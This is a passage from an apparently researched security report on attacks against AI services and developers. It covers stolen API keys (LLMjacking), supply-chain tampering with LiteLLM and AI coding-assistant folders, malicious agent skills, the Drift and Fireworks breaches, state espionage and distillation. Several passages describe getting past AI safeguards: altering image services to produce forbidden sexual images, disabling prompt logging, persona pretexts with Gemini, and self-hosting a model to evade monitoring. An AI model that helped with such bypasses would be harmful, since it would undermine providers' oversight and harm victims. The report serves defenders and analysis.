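Another user was a student at a Russian university who was working on a chatbot to show students their timetables and marks. Amazon and other American companies had restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sysdig believes the student reached the model through a bot outside the country that ran on stolen credentials. The student was technically evading sanctions, but had no visible connection to the Russian state.

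Sysdig could read these prompts only because the users, or the people who supplied their access, hadn't checked whether the victim's account was recording prompts. More careful attackers checked and avoided accounts that did, and some switched the recording off. The 95% figure therefore describes careless users in 2024 and is much less likely to include professional criminals or spies.

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows another reason to buy stolen access, which is to make images that AI services forbid. Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that the group had collected its customers' exposed credentials, used them to get into AI services, altered what those services would produce, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden images. In February 2025 the company named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain,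 Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said some participants made the tools, others sold them on, and the rest used them.

The users made sexual images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities, which the services were supposed to refuse. These buyers wanted a model that would do what a normal account wouldn't, and an account in someone else's name, which a discount alone would not have given them. The suppliers' motive was money, since Microsoft says they offered different levels of service at different prices. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case, and the company had reason to stress outsiders' misuse of its products over any weakness in its own safeguards.

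Hackers also benefit from anonymity. An AI company can ban an account that asks for help with an attack, and may pass its records to the police. If the request comes through a stolen key and a mixer, the account leads back to the key's owner. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Sugue's publication that attackers scale up by "stealing tokens from unwitting third parties", and that protecting access would also protect everybody else from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

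Some people seek access to models that are not on general sale. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because the model was so capable at hacking. The group reportedly got in partly by using the access that one member had as a worker for an Anthropic contractor. Its members shared an interest in unreleased models, and one told Bloomberg that they wanted to try the model, not cause damage. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's systems.

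Curiosity is a believable motive here, though the evidence for it comes mainly from someone with good reason to sound harmless. The reported group did not need a copy of the model's weights. The motive is little guide to a company's exposure, because a criminal gang or an intelligence service could have tried the same route to Mythos Preview for quite different purposes.

### The thefts that responders never see

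Google reports "multiple incidents" without giving a number, so its cases don't establish how common LLMjacking is or whether it affects financial companies more than hospitals. Even a company that notices a strange charge may just cancel the key and settle the bill with its provider, without ever calling an investigator.

Experiments with decoy keys suggest that a company may have no unusual bill to investigate until long after its keys are stolen. Heaton recounts that researchers at Stony Brook University in New York put working keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic services inside 300 decoy software packages and published them without any advertising. A program tested one Amazon key in less than eight seconds. No unusual charges appeared on the OpenAI keys for weeks, until someone used up the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves had checked the keys, sold them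 and held them until a buyer was ready.

Thieves drained only the keys with unrestricted permissions. This supports the idea that they choose keys by what they can buy with them, although the evidence comes from a single experiment with bait keys.

Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reports that the 768 keys still gave full control of the Amazon cloud accounts they belonged to, and that 88% of all the leaked credentials the researchers tested still worked. A leaked key that still works may not have been abused, but its owner either hasn't noticed the leak or hasn't dealt with it.

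Patient thieves could also keep each victim's loss too small for anybody to call for help. If a reseller spread $1 million of use evenly over 1,000 stolen keys, each victim would lose $1,000. That could easily pass for normal growth in a large company where staff are using AI more every month. The huge bills in Google's report come from thieves who were greedy or in a hurry, and there is no way to tell from those cases how many other thieves were more careful.

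## Criminal cases: AI suppliers, software components and extortion

Collecting leaked keys one at a time is slow. A criminal who breaks into a company that stores its customers' keys can take hundreds at once, along with any data those customers have sent the company. Criminals did this several times in 2025 and 2026, to AI suppliers and to projects that maintain shared AI software. Others stole companies' AI models and research and demanded money from the owners.

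### Why one break-in reaches many companies

Few large organisations run every part of an AI system themselves. The aircraft parts maker might rent its model from one company, connect to it through a free software package from a second, and pay a third to analyse employees' conversations with the assistant. Each supplier needs a copy of some data or a key to where it is stored. Even if the manufacturer's network is secure, a thief can get its transcripts from the company that analyses them.

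The risk adds up quickly. Suppose a company depends on 20 AI suppliers and components, and each has a 3% chance of a serious break-in in any year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

These figures are invented, and real suppliers vary a lot. A supplier, like a popular software component, appeals to attackers because one break-in can let them exploit many victims.

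All of this applies to suppliers of any kind, but people know unusually little about what data AI suppliers hold. An AI supplier may store whatever people typed into a chat box, which is harder to predict than what a payroll company stores.

A thief who breaks in through an AI supplier may have no interest in AI, so in each case the AI system may have been the target or only a means of access.

### LiteLLM and TeamPCP

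LiteLLM is a gateway that connects a company's programs to its LLM providers. It needs the company's API keys, so a single installation can hold keys for every provider the company uses.

In late March 2026 TeamPCP (UNC6780) claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM. Google traces the operation from the first tampering to the money:

1. The group got into the projects through compromised packages and malicious proposals for code changes.
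2. It added a program that steals credentials, which Google calls SANDCLOCK.
3. The program copied valuable secrets, such as Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens, from the automated systems that assemble software.
4. TeamPCP turned those secrets into money through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

The group appears to have targeted AI software more as a way into companies than as an end in itself. It also tampered with Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws, and with projects of Checkmarx, a security company. Neither is mainly an AI product, but many companies run them, like LiteLLM, in places where secrets are accessible. The secrets that Google names are also useful for getting into almost any part of a company.

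Google warned that the tampering with LiteLLM could expose many AI keys, which thieves could use for ordinary break-ins. Its forensic evidence showed attackers trying to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks, where they could deploy ransomware or steal data for extortion. Google says an intruder could also use a company's own AI tools to search for sensitive files, but it doesn't describe a case of this.

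Mandiant handled many incidents connected with these thefts, but Google does not say how many companies lost secrets or later faced a ransom demand. Counting them would be hard because someone who buys a stolen cloud key and encrypts a company's servers has no reason to say where the key came from, so the victim may never learn that the attack started with an AI gateway.

### Coding assistants and OpenClaw add-ons

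By September, TeamPCP was making more direct use of AI tools. In *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Coker (2026) describes Dustmaker, a newer credential-stealing program that the group spread through tampered packages in several major public software repositories. Dustmaker stole tokens that let the group publish new versions of other people's packages, and those versions passed automated trust checks.

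Dustmaker also put malicious files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use, or altered files already there. Developers expect these folders to contain many files they didn't write, so the additions are easy to miss.

TeamPCP then collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. Since the group had found buyers for AI access, it was at least part of the aim of these thefts, though probably only one of several products the group sold. Google also found another criminal server, with no stated link to TeamPCP, whose operators were sorting more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services and ordinary cloud accounts.

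Coding assistants may indirectly help such thieves by speeding up development. Google thinks the faster pace has probably led programmers to check outside packages less carefully, though this is much harder to prove than the presence of a malicious file.

TeamPCP's malware is now publicly available, and Google expects other criminals to copy its methods. This will make attacks harder to attribute, because finding the malware is weak evidence of who used it.

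Criminals can also get into systems through add-ons for AI agents. OpenClaw is an agent that can run code and read files on its user's computer, and people extend it with add-ons called skills. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported malicious packages disguised as skills, with hidden routines that ran unauthorised commands. Such a skill could download more malware or copy the user's files, because the user has already given OpenClaw the necessary permissions.

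Google doesn't attribute the skills to TeamPCP or name any organisation the skills harmed. It calls the method opportunistic, which fits attackers who publish malicious skills and wait for people to install them. They were after whatever the user's computer held, and the agent was useful to them because it had broad access. A large company would be at risk if an employee installed one of these skills on a work laptop. OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill in its public store, though Google notes that even skills written without malicious intent can handle passwords insecurely.

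### The Drift chat agent in 2025

An earlier theft from a supplier affected far more organisations than anyone has documented for LiteLLM. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, chats with visitors to companies' websites. It saves information from these chats in the companies' customer databases, many of which run on Salesforce. To connect to those databases, Drift holds access tokens, which let one program into another without a password.

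In August 2025 a thief used stolen tokens for Drift, a chat agent, to copy records from the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organisations in about ten days. The victims included Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. The tokens let the thief query each database as if they were Drift, so they never had to trick the agent itself.

Google's investigators found that the thief searched the stolen records for Amazon keys, passwords and other credentials, which customers often paste into support requests. They judged that collecting these credentials was the main purpose. The thief used the AI product only to gain access, and a scheduling tool with the same tokens would have worked equally well. But companies connect chat agents to their customer records to make the agents more useful, so AI products are likely to hold a growing share of these tokens.

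### The two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, mostly for open-weight models. It has over 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Attackers got into its systems twice in October.

| | First breach, discovered 6 October | Second breach, 24 October |
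|---|---|---|
| Way in | Fireworks' own internal credentials | An outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines |
| What the attackers reached | Customers' API keys and other secrets, account and billing records, datasets, incomplete model weights | More customer data, in tens of thousands of files according to one unnamed source |
| Attacker | A known group that wants money | Not named |

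David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, notes that Fireworks hasn't explained how the attackers first got its internal credentials. A victim's first statement after a break-in often describes only what it has found so far. Fireworks at first said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later, after Palo Alto Networks had investigated, it reported that the attackers had reached both in a limited number of accounts.

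Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, received a similar correction. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told the company on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customers' data, and Notion's deletion could not remove any copies they had already made.

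The data included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and for the vast majority of those, no label connected a conversation to its author or company. The text of a conversation can still identify them, for example if someone asked for help with a letter to a named client. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the assistant.

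Fireworks also says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its inference service (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). That statement covers requests passing through its live service, so it probably doesn't contradict Notion's account, which concerns a stored dataset of past conversations. Notion used Fireworks to sort those conversations for a feature that showed customers how they were using AI.

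### What the attackers did with Fireworks' customers

The consequences were more extensive for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker used a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks. The key gave access to stored records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, which exposed API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

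The attacker used the credentials stolen at Fireworks to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there into archived source code, support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of those further credentials to place tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an AI coding tool, in the store where Cursor's users get add-ons. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

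Uber's loss in the Fireworks breach was more conventional. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the breach exposed the licence records of more than 149,000 people. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) adds that the victims were drivers and that the stolen data also included names and addresses. Uber had built a separate cloud environment for its supplier, and the attacker entered it with the supplier's valid credentials. This did not trigger Uber's alerts, presumably because the attacker looked like the supplier.

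David's timeline dates the intrusion into Uber's data to 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and began to contain it. Uber heard about it on 9 October and cut the connection, so the thief had working credentials for two days while Fireworks already knew something was wrong.

AI may have been the target at Fireworks, which connects the first breach to a group that sells stolen access to language models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company sees the breaches as part of a wave of LLMjacking that Google had described a week earlier. The API keys taken from its customers fit that account well. However, Fireworks has a reason to favour this explanation, because it makes the company look like one of many victims rather than an easy target.

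Driver's licences and a tampered coding tool are harder to explain as part of a scheme to sell cheap access to a model. The group may have taken whatever it could reach, or passed some of the credentials to other criminals. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion. Fireworks also hasn't said who carried out the second breach.

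### Prompts stolen on their way to the model

Most stolen prompts come with no evidence that anyone has read them. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes a way to detect when someone has. Moore's employer Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, hid bait (a unique web link or a set of credentials) in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services between July and November 2026. If anybody used the bait, the researchers knew that somebody had read the prompt containing it.

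The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the bait exposed break-ins at three inference providers. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

In the largest theft, an attacker took a couple of hundred planted Amazon keys in late October. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to a single provider, so it could work out where and when the theft had happened. During a few short periods, the attacker captured every request Dragos sent. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos considers it almost certain that the same traffic included real customers' prompts.

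The thief tried some keys within hours, looked through the cloud accounts they seemed to belong to, and searched for more secrets. The thief also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and to keep access by adding new users. This looks a lot like LLMjacking. The prompts were valuable for the credentials inside them, which made an AI provider a good place to look.

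Bait of this kind detects only thieves who act on what they read. A competitor's spy who copied the same traffic to study product plans would have ignored a stray Amazon key, and Dragos would not have detected the theft. The experiment therefore gives a minimum number of break-ins and probably overstates the share of attackers who are after keys.

One attacker appears to have been inside two of the three providers, because a single rented server used secrets planted at both. On 1 November the attacker began checking keys with ARTEX, the free testing tool that Amazon's decoys also recorded. Anyone can download ARTEX, so this is weak evidence that the two sets of attackers were the same.

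Dragos also found people reading customers' prompts without breaking into any system. On one marketplace for AI computing, individuals attracted customers by offering models at the lowest prices, then recorded their prompts. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand.

Ordinary suppliers may also keep more than they promise. A Chinese AI laboratory opened links hidden in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no storage. A web crawler could explain most of this, but not why somebody posted one link in a Chinese workplace chat, where six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Breaking a promise about storage is different from burglary, but the customer loses control of the prompt either way.

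In November, OpenRouter, a gateway that sends customers' requests to many inference providers, responded to the findings by removing three providers. It also stopped offering 125 model connections as "Zero Data Retention", which means that the provider stores no prompts. OpenRouter notified customers who might have lost data and said that nobody had broken into its own systems. The three providers it removed may not be the three with intruders, since many other suppliers had mishandled prompts.

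Promises not to store data protect against some thefts but not others. The records that the attacker copied through Fireworks contained no conversations from Cursor customers who had switched on Privacy Mode, because Cursor had not kept them. But as Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". In Dragos's largest case, the attacker would still have had a copy of every prompt even if the provider had deleted each one a second after answering it.

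### Ransoms for models, prompts and research

On 8 September 2026, Google published findings on criminals who steal companies' data and extort them. According to Coker, criminals in several operations during the second quarter of 2026 stole models, prompts, source code, agents' skills and related research, and threatened to release them unless the owner paid. The victims were in technology, health care, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, in North America and Europe.

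A company may pay to keep its prompts secret because the standing instructions and skills that turn a general model into a useful product can take months to write and test, and a rival could copy them in minutes. Stored conversations may also contain patients' details or unannounced plans. A company's own model is usually worth even more, especially if the company trained it on data that competitors don't have.

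Suppose a gang spends $20,000 on an attempt against a drug company and has a one in five chance of getting in. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the company will pay $1 million. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, the gang's expected gain is

0.2 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 − $20,000 = $40,000

These numbers are also invented, but they show how an extortionist could profit from a company's small in-house model even if nobody else wants it.

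The gangs asked for money, so their motive is clear, but the published findings don't establish whether they went looking for AI material. Criminals were stealing source code and drug research for ransom long before companies had language models. A gang that copies everything on a server in 2026 will end up with some AI files simply because companies now have more of them. Evidence that a gang searched specifically for model files, or based its ransom demand on them, would show that AI was the aim.

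They don't show how common these operations are, either, and the list of sectors could partly reflect who calls investigators in.

None of the extortion cases involves a defence body, although Google says that attackers of various kinds have targeted AI material in government and military organisations. Its main example is UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group. A defence ministry is a poor target for extortion because it is much less likely to pay than a drug company and much more likely to have state investigators helping it. It is also less likely to disclose a demand.

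### Frontier models and the losses around them

All of these cases are consistent with Google's view that frontier models resisted direct compromise. TeamPCP attacked the software that companies use to reach the models. Thieves took keys, files and traffic from Fireworks and the other inference providers. Weights in a storage account are as easy to copy as any other file there, and nothing suggests that the criminals who stole models first had to defeat the models' defences.

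The thefts are also consistent with the prediction that criminals will not take the weights of leading models. Fireworks' attackers reached incomplete weights belonging to customers, and no public account describes an extortion victim losing a frontier model. But the prediction is little help in judging the safety of the many smaller models that companies train for themselves, which criminals do take when they can.

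"Direct compromise" is also a narrow standard. The May publication in which Google made that judgement also describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and then used it to look for flaws in routers and other devices. Because they did not take control of the model, Google can count Gemini as resilient even though the hackers got some use out of it.

Cursor made a similar distinction about the tampered copies of the Claude Code extension. The attacker had not exploited any flaw in Anthropic's product, and Anthropic had not published the copies. Users who installed one still had malicious software on their computers, and Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove the malware.

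## State cases: spying on AI research and stealing money

Spies don't have to sell what they steal or demand a ransom, so their victims may never receive the kind of bill or threat that reveals a criminal attack. The espionage group UNC6508 broke into a North American medical research institution in September 2023 and was still active there in November 2025. AI was one of the subjects it was collecting information on.

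### Two years in a research network

*Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes Google's investigation of the group. The group's victims in the United States and Canada included hospitals, leading academic centres, military health institutions, advocacy groups and health regulators, which together employ thousands of people and have research budgets in the billions of dollars. Google has not named the victims or said how many there were. Patrick Whitsell, one of the investigators, says in CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* that the known victims are probably only a fraction of the total.

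The group got in through REDCap, a web platform that hospitals and universities use to build study databases. Google couldn't establish how the group broke into the first server, but saw it looking for outdated copies of REDCap at several organisations. REDCap lets administrators keep an old version running beside the new one, so a server can have the latest update and still contain flaws that the update fixed.

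Three months later the group installed INFINITERED, malware written for REDCap. It copied itself into each new version during upgrades, so updating the server didn't remove it. It recorded usernames and passwords from the login page, encrypted them and hid them in one of REDCap's database tables. The hackers could run commands on the server by sending it a web cookie that began with a secret phrase.

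The hackers collected passwords this way for more than a year. They eventually used the stolen REDCap logins to get into an administrator's account on the wider network, evidently because some people had reused passwords.

From then on, the hackers could steal email without any malware. Google Workspace, the office software the victim used, lets administrators write content compliance rules, which check messages for particular words and can forward the ones that match. A hospital might use one to stop patients' records leaving by email. The hackers created a rule called "Patroit" (their spelling), which looked for nearly 150 keywords, search terms and email addresses, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Workspace sent a hidden copy of each matching message to a Gmail account the group controlled. Google had not seen a China-linked group use this method before.

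The rule left security staff with little to notice, since forwarding email is a normal Workspace function. The hackers also connected only from US internet addresses, one of which belonged to an ASUS router they had hijacked. Google has since disabled the Gmail account.

The operation fits the prediction that states, like criminals, will get in with stolen credentials and tampered software. It also shows that how attackers get in is little guide to their purpose. Errol Weiss, security chief of an organisation that helps health-care bodies share information about threats, told Cybersecurity Dive that intruders could later use the same access for extortion or disruption. A gang with that administrator's password could have encrypted the university's files within a day.

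### What the search terms show

Investigators often have to infer a spy's aims from what was stolen, which is difficult when the spy copied everything within reach. The Patroit rule is better evidence because the hackers wrote it for their own use, and it wouldn't have worked unless it accurately described what they wanted.

Google sorts the terms into geo-strategic policy, military strategy, advanced technology and medical research. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* lists more specific subjects, including drones, naval assets, military command units and research on offensive hacking. Some terms caught all email to or from a large defence company, while others were the addresses of individuals at smaller ones, according to Luke McNamara, a senior Google analyst, in *PRC-linked spies hid inside medical and military networks* (Lyons,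 2026).

AI was probably a small part of the list. Google has published the subjects but not the terms, so outsiders can't count them. AI appears under advanced technology, alongside uncrewed vehicles. McNamara said that defence made up "a significant bulk" of the terms, and the rest also had to cover foreign policy and medicine. If ten terms were about AI, they would make up about 7% of the list. The full title of Google's report lists the group's four interests alphabetically, so AI's position at the front doesn't show that it was the main one.

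The number of terms is a rough measure of interest, though, because one broad phrase like "machine learning" would catch far more email than the address of one engineer at a small defence company.

The list is also a poor match for a medical university, which is an odd place to look for military plans in the Indo-Pacific, even if some of its researchers work with the armed forces. The hackers may have had a standing list of their sponsor's interests and used it wherever they got in. Google similarly infers that the group may have had targets well beyond medical research. It also thinks that people maintained the list by hand, because several terms were misspelled.

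The most revealing term was "Chikungunya", a virus spread by mosquitoes. An outbreak began in China's Guangdong province in July 2025, while the hackers were still in the university's systems. This suggests whoever used the stolen email had a practical interest in public health in southern China. It is far from proof, because the French island of Réunion also had a large outbreak that year, and one or two of the nearly 150 terms could match the news by coincidence.

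The terms show what the group wanted but not what it got. A medical researcher's email about AI may well concern software that reads X-rays, which would be of little use for building a drone. The group is known to have taken email this way, but not a model, its weights or its training data. The nearest match among the threat models is RAND's category of know-how.

### A model running on the victims' computers

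In September 2026 Google added that it suspected UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model in cloud accounts the group had broken into. Google is much more certain that the group stole the email.

eSecurity Planet gives two likely reasons. The hackers got computing power that they didn't have to pay for, and they avoided the monitoring that commercial AI services carry out. Research institutions already use a lot of computing, so their staff may not notice one more large job.

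Google's February 2026 report shows why state hackers would want to avoid that monitoring. UNC795, a China-based group, used Google's Gemini model several days a week to fix its code and research intrusions. Google says its safety systems reacted to the group's requests, Gemini refused to build anything that broke the rules, and Google then disabled the group's accounts. Another Chinese group, APT31, pretended to be a security researcher to get Gemini's help, and also lost its accounts. Hackers who run a model themselves don't have to invent a cover story, and no AI company keeps a record of what they ask.

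A third possible reason is that the model could read stolen documents where they were stored. The Patroit rule could only match words and patterns, so it would have missed a discussion of drones that used none of the listed terms. A language model can select messages by meaning, and the hackers would then only need to send out a short summary. Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails shows that models can do this kind of work cheaply. It is only a guess that UNC6508 used its model this way.

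This would look like LLMjacking or cryptojacking on a cloud bill. A university that found an unexplained graphics processor running might delete it, change one password and assume it had dealt with a petty thief. But if the attacker was UNC6508, the forwarding rule would still be copying email.

### Attempts on AI laboratories

Few state attacks on the companies that build the leading models have become public. In the clearest case, which the email security company Proofpoint reported in May 2024, hackers emailed fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to be connected to one leading American AI organisation. The hackers asked for technical help with an AI tool and attached a file that would have installed SugarGh0st, a program for controlling somebody else's computer.

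In October 2024 OpenAI published its own account in *Influence and cyber operations*. SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and emailed the SugarGh0st malware to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of work inboxes, and the company said the attempt failed.

Proofpoint noted that the emails coincided with news that the US government was considering limits on China's access to American AI. It thought hackers aligned with China might be trying to steal what Chinese companies could no longer buy, but it didn't have enough evidence to tie the campaign to a specific government aim. The malware never gave the hackers a way into OpenAI, so there were no search terms or stolen files to show what they wanted.

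The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an earlier hacker had entered OpenAI's internal message forum in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, without reaching the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they didn't inform the FBI. Outsiders would have found it hard to distinguish this theft from espionage, and the hacker took the kind of material that UNC6508 later looked for in other people's email.

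In February 2026 Google stated that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced state-backed groups. The detailed part of the same report limits this claim to attacks on frontier models during 2025 by groups that Google tracks. The claim therefore doesn't cover SweetSpecter's emails, which weren't sent in 2025, or UNC6508's thefts, in which the group took email about AI rather than a model.

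The word "tracks" matters even more, because UNC6508 was in the university's systems for well over a year before Google knew about the group. Lyons and SecurityWeek date the discovery to early 2025, and CyberScoop to late 2025. A similarly skilled group that entered an AI laboratory in mid-2025 could easily have still been there, undetected, when Google published its statement. The lack of observed attacks is decent evidence that states weren't attacking frontier models frequently and clumsily, but it can't rule out a few careful break-ins.

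States may also have less reason to break in. Google points out that spies once had to do so to get advanced technology, but now anyone with ordinary paid access to a model can try to copy some of its abilities by questioning it.

Google's findings later in the year made the February statement less reassuring but did not overturn it. According to eSecurity Planet, Google's researchers said in September that UNC6508 had targeted proprietary AI research. Such research is much closer to a laboratory's secrets than medical email is, but this is still theft of research rather than an attack on a frontier model. In November Google led its next update with attackers who had moved from simple prompts to autonomous teams of AI agents. That describes a change in how attackers use AI, which has no direct bearing on whether states attack the models themselves.

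Taken literally, the statement is compatible with all of these cases. But it doesn't mean that state hackers leave AI developers alone, since SweetSpecter had tried to infect OpenAI's staff two years earlier.

### The Binance theft

North Korean hackers often want money, which makes their operations look more like organised crime than espionage. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the bureau's name for a set of North Korean hacking operations against cryptocurrency companies.

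In 2024 a United Nations panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on such companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total. The money reportedly helped pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. If the FBI is right, the Binance theft brought in more than twice as much as those 58 attacks combined.

With a prize this large, an attacker can afford a very long shot. Suppose the preparations cost $10 million, the top of the range for RAND's OC4 operations. Ignoring any punishment, the attempt would break even at a success rate of

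$10 million ÷ $6.3 billion ≈ 0.16%

or about one in 630. Money launderers would take a share and some of the coins might be frozen, but the thieves could lose half of the haul and still break even at one in 315.

According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attack took months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Fake recruitment is an established North Korean method. Google's February report describes another North Korean group, UNC2970, that poses as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry and had used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries.

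The AI tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new part of the hack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

The previous record theft supports Segal's view. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for that too. The hackers tampered with the wallet software Bybit relied on, so its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The theft did not depend on hijacking an AI tool, so thieves this skilled don't need one.

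However, the only new step in an attack can also be the one that made it work. Someone who hijacks an AI tool that can read a company's code or operate its internal systems gains the same abilities, and the tool's activity may look normal to anybody watching. How much the tool mattered depends on whether the thieves had another way to reach the money. The Bybit case shows that other ways exist at some exchanges, but it doesn't show that one existed at Binance.

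There is much less doubt about the motive. The thieves hijacked the AI tool in the course of stealing cryptocurrency, much as the Drift thief used a chat agent's tokens to get into customer databases. The Binance case could reasonably be counted as an attack on an AI system, but not as a case of attackers who wanted AI.

### Denials, and what an outsider can check

Vicens (2026) reports in *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* that the Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about UNC6508, and that Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning illegal hacking. China has responded to similar accusations about other groups. Fortune's *China calls Google's hacking claims 'far-fetched and unprofessional'* (2023) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson responding to a report on attacks against hundreds of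 public agencies and other organisations. In February 2026 an embassy spokesperson responded to Google's findings about hacking in 42 countries by saying that cyber security is a common challenge, Firstpost reported. North Korea has also denied earlier accusations, including that it hacked Sony Pictures in 2014.

These denials are weak evidence, because a government would issue them whether or not it was responsible. The accusations also need checking, which is only partly possible.

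Whitsell and colleagues at Google attribute the intrusions to the cluster UNC6508 with "high confidence". They give no confidence level for the group's link with China, and say only that its priorities match those of past Chinese state espionage. In news coverage, Lyons nevertheless calls the hackers "Chinese government spies", and CyberScoop says the group works at the behest of China's government. They may be right, but Google's published evidence doesn't establish this.

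| Claim | Google's evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| One group carried out the intrusions | The same malware, overlapping servers and similar victims | Whether the malware is on a particular server |
| It wanted defence, technology and medical secrets | The search terms in the email rule | Very little, since only the subjects and a few terms are public |
| It serves China's interests | The choice of subjects, and methods like those of earlier groups | The date of the Guangdong outbreak |
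| Beijing ordered the campaign | None published | Nothing |

The first claim is the easiest to test. Google published digital fingerprints of the malicious files and a rule for detecting them, so anyone who runs a REDCap server can search it for INFINITERED. Other security companies can examine the code to check whether it steals passwords as Google describes. But the overlaps between the group's servers are visible mainly to Google. Other researchers can't rely on their own older records either, because Google says UNC6508 doesn't overlap with any publicly known group.

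The technical clues that Google released lead to a hijacked router in the United States and a Gmail account from a service that creates them in bulk, not to China. A careful group from China or anywhere else would leave similar clues. The case for a Chinese group therefore rests largely on the search terms. Google could strengthen it considerably by publishing them, but this might expose the people whose addresses are on the list.

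Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to check in one respect, because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published the addresses that held the stolen coins, so independent analysts could trace the money and see whether it passed through the same addresses as the proceeds of earlier thefts. But the ledger doesn't show who controls an address, so to link the theft to North Korea, outsiders still depend heavily on what the FBI knows and chooses to release.

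## Service logs and court files: rivals and insiders who copy models

The UNC6508 spies had to break into a university to collect email about AI. A company that wants to imitate a rival's model doesn't need malware, because it can open an account and ask the model questions. An employee of the rival doesn't need malware either, and may be able to copy confidential files from their desk. The evidence about these rivals and insiders comes mostly from AI companies' logs of how customers use their models, and from the courts.

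### Why a rival wants another model's answers

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns from trillions of tokens of general text, and then from a much smaller set of examples that show it how to solve a problem, write a program or use a tool. Another model's answers are most useful in the second stage. The copier collects questions with the stronger model's answers, and adjusts the weaker model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

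loss = −log P(answer | question)

P is the probability that the weaker model (the "student") gives to the answer that the stronger model (the "teacher") wrote. If training raises P from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Over thousands of examples, the student learns to answer like the teacher, even on questions that weren't in the training set.

A company might prefer a rival's model to a staff of specialists because the model can be far cheaper. Suppose, using invented prices, that an expert charges $50 to write a worked solution and a leading model produces one for five cents. Then 150,000 solutions would cost $7.5 million from experts and $7,500 from the model.

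A copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of getting such scores from Claude by asking it to mark answers against set criteria.

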